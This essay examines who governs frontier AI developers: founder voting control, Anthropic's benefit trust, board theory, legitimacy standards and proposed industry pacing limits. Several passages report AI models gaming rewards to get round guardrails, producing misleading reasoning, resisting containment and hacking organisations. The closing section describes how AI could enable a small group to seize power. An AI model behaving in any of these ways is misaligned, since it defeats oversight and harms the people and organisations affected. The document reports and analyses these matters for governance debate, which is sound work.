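# Who should control the long-run direction of advanced AI: company leaders, long-term benefit trusts and public accountability

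## Which decisions are at stake, and who makes them now?

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes ChatGPT; Google, Meta, SpaceX and several Chinese firms compete with them. Many of the people who run these companies expect to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their decision rights (the recognised power to make, approve or block a decision) come from company law and shareholders' voting rights, much as they would at a carmaker.

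Critics doubt that this is enough for a technology with such reach. Some question the leaders' competence, and others question their legitimacy, meaning their right to make decisions that bind or affect other people. Anthropic has tried to address part of this concern with a Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the trust"), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect and remove a majority of its directors.

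People determine the long-run direction of AI through specific decisions made at particular times: whether to train a stronger model, whether to release it or keep it for internal use, whom to sell it to, what values to train into it, how far to automate AI research, and when to stop.

### What the companies decide

Training a stronger model takes computing power, money and staff that a developer could use for something else. Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anyone can check that Anthropic doesn't offer these products, but the reason is the company's own account, given in a document meant to sell shares.

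Once a model exists, its owner can sell it, restrict access to it or keep it for internal use. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps with little supervision). The company had no plans to release it and called it one of many exploratory versions it trains in the normal course of research (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

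OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, presenting the delay as the fulfilment of an old promise to act if capabilities outran safety work. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold but that it would soon release the model broadly, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That may well have been a sensible compromise, but OpenAI alone wrote the threshold, judged that the model had reached it and chose what to do next.

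The choice of customers has been just as contentious. In early 2026 Anthropic held out against the US Defense Department on safety grounds. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A federal court in California ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to the chronology in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's leaders could refuse for their own company, but they had no control over whether the military got a frontier model from another company.

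Decisions about values get less attention. Every developer decides which requests its models should refuse, whose instructions take priority when a user and a business customer want different things, and how models should handle contested moral and political questions. Staff write these choices down and train the models to follow them, so a small team can set a rule that affects everyone who uses the product.

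Automating AI research means using today's models to build their successors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's prospectus as making this the core of its business plan. On his reading, Anthropic means to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Outsiders have few occasions to notice decisions about how much human checking to keep in this process, because those decisions involve no customer or launch date.

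The remaining decision is whether to stop development, or at least wait. According to Axios, Anthropic held in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators but will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too.

### The argument over unreleased models

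Several of these decisions became urgent at once in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. By their account, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Those models are far more powerful than anything on sale, and researchers have found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

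The sources gave Mills two technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety guardrails. Second, researchers have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models now show less of that reasoning and sometimes produce a misleading version of it.

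Some staff think the problem can be fixed. Others want the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them publicly, and some say the companies should stop training new models entirely.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited delays to the first stage of a recent model's training, which allowed time for more security.

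Anonymous testimony cannot settle how dangerous the models are, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. It is better evidence of a serious disagreement, which neither quoted reply denies. Anthropic's point about internal use is also strong and weakens the case for treating release as the most important decision. Mills linked unreleased models to some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. But Anthropic's promise that it "may" hold back leaves the choice with Anthropic. Employees told Mills that they fear executives will put profits ahead of safety. They can argue, leak or resign, but they have no recognised power to block a release.

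### How a company divides a decision

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, usually with one vote per share. The board oversees the company and appoints and removes the chief executive, who runs it with the other executives. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) describes how shareholders generally keep a vote on board members, auditors, mergers and new share issues, and delegate other decisions. Decisions about products are among those they delegate.

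Frontier developers have modified this pattern in two main ways. One is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company and a stated public purpose. This duty does not give the people affected a vote. Anthropic is a PBC, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

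The other modification is the supervoting share, which carries more votes than an ordinary share of equal value. A founder who keeps supervoting shares can sell most of the company as ordinary shares and still win every shareholder vote.

To see what any of these people control, it helps to take a single decision apart. Fama and Jensen split it into four steps:

- *initiation*, in which someone proposes a course of action;
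- *ratification*, in which someone chooses which proposals go ahead;
- *implementation*, in which someone carries out the approved proposal;
- *monitoring*, in which someone measures how the decision-makers performed and rewards or punishes them.

Fama and Jensen grouped proposing decisions (initiation) and carrying them out (implementation) as "decision management", because the same people usually do both. They grouped approving decisions (ratification) and monitoring as "decision control". They argued that when managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, an organisation survives by giving decision management and decision control to different people. Otherwise managers can serve themselves at the owners' expense. They found this separation in large companies, big professional partnerships and nonprofits, each with some kind of board at the top.

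Suppose a developer has just finished testing a powerful new model. The chief executive holds decision management, which means their team proposes releasing the model with certain restrictions and carries out the release if the board approves. The board holds decision control. It can approve or reject the plan, review the results and, if they are bad enough, replace the chief executive.

A trust like Anthropic's does not approve or monitor a release itself, but it chooses most of the people who do. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the trust appoints directors and gives advice but does not run operations or set strategy. In Fama and Jensen's terms, it stands roughly where shareholders stand in an ordinary company,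 except that it has no money at risk. This is deliberate, so that trustees can judge a release on grounds other than their own gain. Trustees who object to a release can act indirectly, by electing different directors who can then overrule or replace the chief executive, but the model may be in use by then.

A board's control is also limited. Company law does not generally require a board vote on a training run or a product launch, so directors approve only what executives bring to them or what they think to ask for. Fama and Jensen expected the managers who sit on a board to be its most influential members, because they have detailed knowledge that outsiders lack. That gap must be wide at a frontier developer, where an outside director depends on the company's own researchers to find out whether a model hides its reasoning.

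A larger difficulty in applying the theory to AI is that Fama and Jensen were explaining how investors protect their money. Their risk-bearers are shareholders, who chose to invest, can spread their savings over many companies and can sell. If a model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, much of the loss falls on people who did none of those things. The argument that those who manage a risk borne by others need independent controllers seems stronger for these people than for shareholders, but the mechanism Fama and Jensen described gives them no part in choosing the controllers.

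### Who chooses the controllers

Even for investors, board oversight depends on a last resort: outsiders can replace a failing board by buying up the shares or campaigning for votes. Fama and Jensen thought this threat made it safe to leave boards in the hands of insiders and experts. Supervoting shares remove the threat when they give a founder most of the votes, because outsiders can't then win a vote to replace the board.

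The theory also predicts that where the same few people both manage and control a company, they will own most of it and so bear most of the losses from their own mistakes. The leading AI companies do not fit this prediction. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, by the figures in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), yet they cast 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share. At SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, Elon Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. Each Class B share carries ten votes, and Class B holders elect a majority of the directors, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*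 reports that Musk controls 85% of the vote.

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta have a more conventional formal structure. Shareholders elect every director each year, as Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) show. But Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds more than 61% of Meta's, according to an undated shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet's June 2026 meeting failed.

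Zuckerberg's voting majority makes Meta a "controlled company" under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange, which exempts it from the usual requirement that most directors be independent. *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) reports that SpaceX has claimed the same status. Meta nevertheless lists eleven of its twelve directors as independent. Independence in this sense concerns a director's ties to the company, and Zuckerberg's votes still decide whether each of the eleven is elected.

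Meta's board argues that founder control lets the company focus on the long term, and a founder who cannot lose a vote can make a costly safety decision that other shareholders would resist. But he can also ignore their warnings. Meta spent years fending off shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, as The Straits Times noted.

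The table compares these companies with OpenAI, under the structure it adopted in October 2025, and Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, under the rules of its 2014 listing in New York. Alibaba differs from Anthropic in that a partnership of senior managers, rather than a body of outsiders, picks the candidates for most board seats. Voting rules don't fully explain who controls a company in any country, and in China especially they leave out the influence of the state.

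| Company | Who elects the board | Who holds the votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven directors; shareholders, including the co-founders' company, elect three | The co-founders' company: 50.1% of the general vote |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors | The Foundation, on board appointments; the shares do not trade publicly |
| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders elect all ten directors each year | Larry Page and Sergey Brin: about 53% |
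| Meta | Shareholders elect all twelve directors each year | Mark Zuckerberg: more than 61% |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Class B shareholders elect a majority; all shareholders elect the rest | Elon Musk: 85% |
| Alibaba | Shareholders elect the directors; the Alibaba Partnership nominates a majority of them | Shareholders: one vote per ordinary share |

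## Are company leaders the people best placed to decide well?

A company leader could make excellent decisions about AI without having any right to make them for everyone else. Leaving that right aside, the case for relying on leaders' judgement has four premises:

- they know their own systems better than anyone outside the company;
- they can act within days, while a legislature may need years;
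- some of them chose this work because they thought AI was dangerous;
- they can refuse a profitable but dangerous step, as long as investors cannot remove them for it.

Critics reply that leaders grow richer as their companies grow, that the job attracts overconfident people who are inclined to build, and that companies fall behind their competitors if they slow down.

### Knowledge and speed

A developer's staff see training runs, internal tests and failures that outsiders do not, but they are still poor at predicting what the next model will be able to do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

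In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reported the logarithm of this figure for several models. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a conversation, about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps, and below 0.8 for recent models with striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He wrote that it had not been clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

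Companies have also been slow to discover or disclose what their models have done. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026. Hugging Face detected an intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Anthropic had to review 141,000 test runs to establish that Claude had hacked three organisations. After an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

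Insiders still know more than anyone else, but partly because they don't share what they know. They could give outside evaluators the same access. Their knowledge is also a better reason to let executives propose and carry out decisions than to let them approve their own proposals.

A stronger argument is that companies can move much faster than political institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A legislature probably couldn't order that in time.

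But a leader can drop a precaution just as quickly. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which match stricter safeguards to more dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic also said its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. The change may have been reasonable, but the company needed nobody else's consent to make it. Passing or repealing a law takes longer than changing a company policy.

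### Who takes the job

Amodei trained as a biologist, entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up cures, and was working on its risks by 2016. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls wondering whether to work in the field. He decided that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, and that a careful company could pull its rivals towards better practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

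The critic Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere. But he argues that Amodei puts commercial ambition first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

Sincere leaders can also be too optimistic because of selection. Suppose a hundred equally able researchers sincerely estimate the chance that building advanced AI ends in catastrophe, with some guessing too high and others too low. If those with the lowest estimates start companies, the founders will be too optimistic even if the hundred are right on average. Amodei's case is a little different because he already believed the risk was serious when he started his company. He was selected for his confidence that his own company would reduce that risk, so that is the belief most likely to be inflated.

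Anthropic's leaders show signs of confidence in their own judgment. The Straits Times reported that the company's draft prospectus described its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Amodei writes that the company has made many mistakes but that its record validates the overall strategy. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the people deciding whether that point had come would be those who most want to continue.

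However, Amodei has changed his mind in public. In Mowshowitz's reading in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he was still arguing in January 2026 that others would go ahead regardless. By September he wanted the industry to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. A leader who was simply overconfident would probably have explained the incident away as another company's failure, which Amodei explicitly refused to do.

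### Money and competition

Anthropic's seven co-founders held about 10% of the company, a stake worth more than $200 billion at its valuation on the first day of trading. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, which would leave them with over $40 billion. The pledge weakens their conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because people who plan to give shares away still want them to be worth more.

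The founders hold a majority of the general vote, which protects their decisions, whether cautious or reckless, from investors. Zuckerberg's majority does the same at Meta. Anthropic warned share buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price. It has also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities.

Voting control does not free the company from its other obligations. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers regardless of how its business does, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026, or about six years at the rate of the third quarter, when revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. More than 80% of that quarter's revenue came from models less than six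 months old, so the company can't go long without a new model.

Anthropic could afford a short pause better than most companies. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its listing raised another $81 billion. The greater danger is falling behind competitors. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, TechCentral.ie reported. David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

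Amodei replies that competition can also reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is his own anecdote, but other leading developers did publish safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first. A framework is easier to copy than a long pause. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

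### Amoral drift

Even leaders who resist these pressures at first may give way over time. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Hart and Zingales consider a listed company that gives up some profit to avoid doing harm. A bidder offers shareholders a premium and plans to raise profits by dropping this restraint. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell, even if they would prefer the company to stay as it is. If directors foresee this, they drop the restraint themselves so that no bidder can outdo them. Even without a bidder, they may drop it because they believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholders' returns.

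The usual remedies take power away from shareholders, for example through shares with unequal voting rights. According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic used such remedies against the wrong people. Employees and cloud suppliers who hold equity ("superstakeholders" in the chapter) profit from growth as investors do, and they can also cripple the company by leaving or cutting off its computing power.

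Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Three months later, a sale of employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so the staff had a lot to lose. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reported that the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita drew a similar lesson, that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain its executives as well as its investors.

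The chapter acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what happened at OpenAI. Employees may have backed Altman because they trusted him or thought the board had behaved badly. Staff with equity also don't always favor growth. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. In November, employees told Axios that the companies should stop training new models, and those with shares were arguing against their own financial interest.

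Anthropic can also reply that all seven founders are still there and now hold most of the general vote. Their majority is a good defence against a hostile bidder, but it would not stop engineers from resigning. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the company lists departure from its mission among its risk factors and names competitive pressure, the loss of senior staff and rapid growth as possible causes.

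Anthropic's history can be read in more than one way. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post from 2024, Amodei once gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The company never firmly promised this in public, and it now competes for the lead. It is hard for outsiders to tell drift from an honest change of mind. One clue is whether the changes always favour growth. The looser safety policy of 2025 favoured it, but the delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 did not.

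The chapter suggests tying employees' share awards to safety results, as judged by a body like Anthropic's trust. But such awards typically depend on performance over three years, and some harms may take much longer to appear.

### What Anthropic would do alone

In his September essay, Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Developers would give outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek coordination with China and other authoritarian states.

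Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and made the rest of its commitments depend on others. Mowshowitz found the same position in the company's October prospectus.

Karpf doubts that even the unilateral step amounts to much. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors. Karpf expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff to end up applying for jobs there. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority held by METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example.

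On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic went further than the prospectus had suggested. It delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that it also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of another. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough.

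So Anthropic's leaders were free to act on a safety judgement, even though six weeks matters in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. But Amodei's proposals suggest the limits of that freedom. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help build successors, while he proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation covering every developer. Anthropic's wait may be shorter partly because the company is being cautious with a first trial. The rest of the gap seems to reflect roughly how much safety he thinks a company has to give up when its rivals face no such rule.

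### The argument over shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal to limit how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safeguards improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Developers would first have to show that they can reliably monitor what their models do. Altman and Brockman proposed using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the limits.

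OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Like Anthropic's delay, this shows that leaders can stop work without waiting for a law. It is weaker evidence of their foresight, because TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that the next cautious company does not face the same competitive disadvantage. In September Altman said that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

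Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that perplexity is a poor speed limit, because it captures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning can then make the model much more capable without changing the score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's figures with a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

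| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on perplexity alone would have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan added that developers could game the measure. A limit could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. He preferred to combine capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how far AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before a model helps to build its successor.

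Kaplan's numbers are persuasive evidence against using a single threshold, but OpenAI had not quite proposed one. Pachocki had already conceded, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reported, that perplexity misses gains made outside pretraining, and wanted other measurements alongside it. Each company also favoured tools it already used. OpenAI tracks perplexity, while Anthropic has embedded evaluators and is trying out a waiting period. This is a reason not to let either company choose the standard alone, though not a reason to dismiss either argument.

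Even with an agreed measure, the limits would still have to be set. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce a limit. OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and other developers test their models on different data. For now, a chief executive who is willing to wait only if rivals also wait would have to trust their claims that they are waiting.

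## Do company leaders have the right to decide for everyone else?

Even if company leaders had the best judgement, that would not settle whether they have the right to decide for everyone else. A surgeon with excellent judgement still needs the patient's consent, and few people would accept a dictator just for being wise. AI companies have their investors' consent, but most of the people their decisions will affect have not consented.

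### Who should have a say

Political theorists often start from the all-affected-interests principle, the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, attributes its appeal to the democratic intuition that people without a say are exposed to forces they can hardly control. By this principle, an accountant has some claim to be heard before a company releases a model that can do their job.

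Working out who counts as affected is much harder. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that whom a decision affects depends on which option wins. For example, releasing a model may affect millions of people, while keeping it private may affect few outside the company. So nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over, but the result depends on who is on the list. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Since almost anything could end up on the agenda, this comes close to giving everyone in the world a vote on everything.

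For most decisions, that conclusion is a good reason to doubt the principle, because nobody thinks people in Peru should vote on a bus timetable in Norway. AI is unusual because the companies accept that their work affects everyone. Anthropic's stated purpose concerns all of humanity, and a leader who expects to build transformative AI can't easily claim that most people are unaffected.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that an ideal democracy could let everyone vote but would still have to limit what they vote on. A similar limit seems sensible for AI. The public has a stronger claim to decide whether anyone may build a system that could escape human control than to decide how a chatbot should word an apology.

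Votes might also need different weights. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that would weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects them compared with others. The vote of a translator whose work a model could replace would count for more than the vote of someone who uses the model to plan holidays. Angell and Huseby also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power and let them spread it across decisions as they like. The first rule would require someone to measure the stakes, and experts disagree most about the largest stakes, such as the chance of a catastrophe.

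Future people are harder still to include. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so the all affected principle doesn't require us to give them a say. A big enough decision today changes who meets whom and which children they have, so most of the people alive in 2200 would never have existed if we had chosen differently. That makes it hard to say that our choice made them worse off. Anyone who still thinks their interests matter needs a different argument, and needs someone to speak for people who cannot vote, which is one of the better reasons for having trustees.

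The principle therefore gives outsiders a claim against company leaders, but it doesn't identify an electorate that could take over from them. A random sample of citizens might stand in for one, but most institutions with worldwide effects have no electorate.

### Standards for institutions that nobody elects

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, asked how to judge bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They separated having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it. If an institution has the right, people have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they think a particular rule is a bad one. Buchanan and Keohane did not require such an institution to be perfectly just or democratically elected. They proposed these tests:

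- *consent*: democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to agree to the institution;
- *minimal moral acceptability*: it does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights;
- *comparative benefit*: it provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better;
- *integrity*: its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals;
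- *openness to challenge*: it justifies its decisions publicly, and outsiders can get the information they need to contest both its decisions and the arrangements for holding it to account.

They treated most of these as strong presumptions and allowed for exceptions. The more of the moral, benefit and integrity tests an institution meets, the stronger its claim.

A company is not a treaty organisation, and it doesn't make rules for states. But Keohane later adapted the standards to places that have neither a strong government nor a genuine democratic public, which describes world politics on AI fairly well.

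When a chief executive decides to release a powerful model, democratic states have consented in a loose sense, since they allow the company to exist and could pass laws to restrain it. But Buchanan and Keohane warned that public control becomes nominal when the chain of delegation grows too long. This chain is very long, running from voters through legislators, company law, shareholders and a board to the executive, and it doesn't include people in other countries.

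The executive would probably pass the minimal moral test, which is deliberately undemanding. To pass on comparative benefit, the executive would have to show that an alternative, such as the same company under outside inspection, would not deliver most of the same new medicines and cheaper software at lower risk. Integrity depends on the company's record. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its next safety level in advance and later dropped that promise, which counts against it, but Buchanan and Keohane had in mind a pattern of egregious failures, not a single revised policy.

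Executives do worst on openness to challenge. Buchanan and Keohane argue that accountability requires a standard, information for those judging whether the person has met it, and a way for them to penalise failure. A chief executive is accountable in this way to a board and, through it, to shareholders. But accountability to the wrong people can make matters worse. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which answered closely to its biggest donor countries and so acted in their interests. A chief executive who answers closely to investors is in much the same position.

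A trust like Anthropic's is an important improvement on this because its trustees can judge the company by a standard other than its returns, and can penalise failure by electing different directors. But they have no more public consent than the executive, because the public doesn't elect them either. To offer a comparative benefit, the trust has to change what the company does, or at least what it would do in a crisis.

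Openness is the hardest test for a trust too, because trustees rely on the company for information and outsiders rely on the trustees to explain their decisions. Buchanan and Keohane compared an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, which entitles the buyer to assume the worst. By that reasoning, trustees who made excellent decisions but never explained them would still have a weak claim to decide for other people.

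Openness can be risky in this field, because a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker. Buchanan and Keohane allowed for such cases by treating openness as a strong presumption that good reasons can override. They also thought that an institution's legitimacy depends on outsiders, including journalists, campaigners and independent experts, who check what insiders say. An evaluator who works inside a developer would strengthen the developer's claim to legitimacy much more if the evaluator could publish bad news without the developer's permission.

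### Three replies

Companies have always made decisions that change other people's lives. Nobody elected the people who brought cars and smartphones into everyday life, and requiring everyone affected to agree first would have stopped nearly all of these decisions. This is a good argument against holding a public vote on each new product.

That argument is weaker as a defence of how AI companies operate now. A drug company also makes consequential decisions, but a regulator has to approve the drug before it goes on sale. In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* noted that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, which largely left the companies to police themselves. TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* pointed out that private leaders matter more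 when governments do less.

Defenders also say that customers and courts already constrain the companies, because customers can leave and victims can sue. But customers can only choose from what is on offer. In a November 2026 post, printed in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei wrote that the leading companies' products do not differ materially in their approach to automating tasks. If he is right, someone who dislikes that approach can't change it by switching from Claude to ChatGPT. Hugging Face's break-in did not result from its choice of product. Courts can award damages to such a victim, but only after the harm and only up to what the company can pay.

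The hardest reply to answer is that no legitimate world body exists to take over from company leaders. Buchanan and Keohane agreed that global democracy was unavailable. They saw no worldwide political community that regularly discusses common problems, and no agreement that the world needs a global government. A federation of existing states would inherit the illegitimacy of the undemocratic ones.

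A company doesn't acquire the right to decide for the world just because it is able to and no one else is. Buchanan and Keohane described a similar error about duties, "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. The lack of an alternative gives a company at most a provisional claim, which weakens as better arrangements become feasible. Some executives seem to accept part of this. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed deliberate pacing but warned that a handful of companies must not control the oversight, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

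### Power without cooperation

Another argument against leaving control with a few people does not depend on any theory of voting. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a country.

Until now, anyone who wanted to take power illegally has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep offices running, and enough workers to turn up. Any of them could refuse, and some coups have failed because people did. If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a would-be ruler no longer needs their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen.

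One risk is open loyalty, in which a government or company replaces staff with AI systems that obey whoever is at the top. A human general might refuse an order to arrest the legislature, but an AI system trained to follow the chain of command might obey it.

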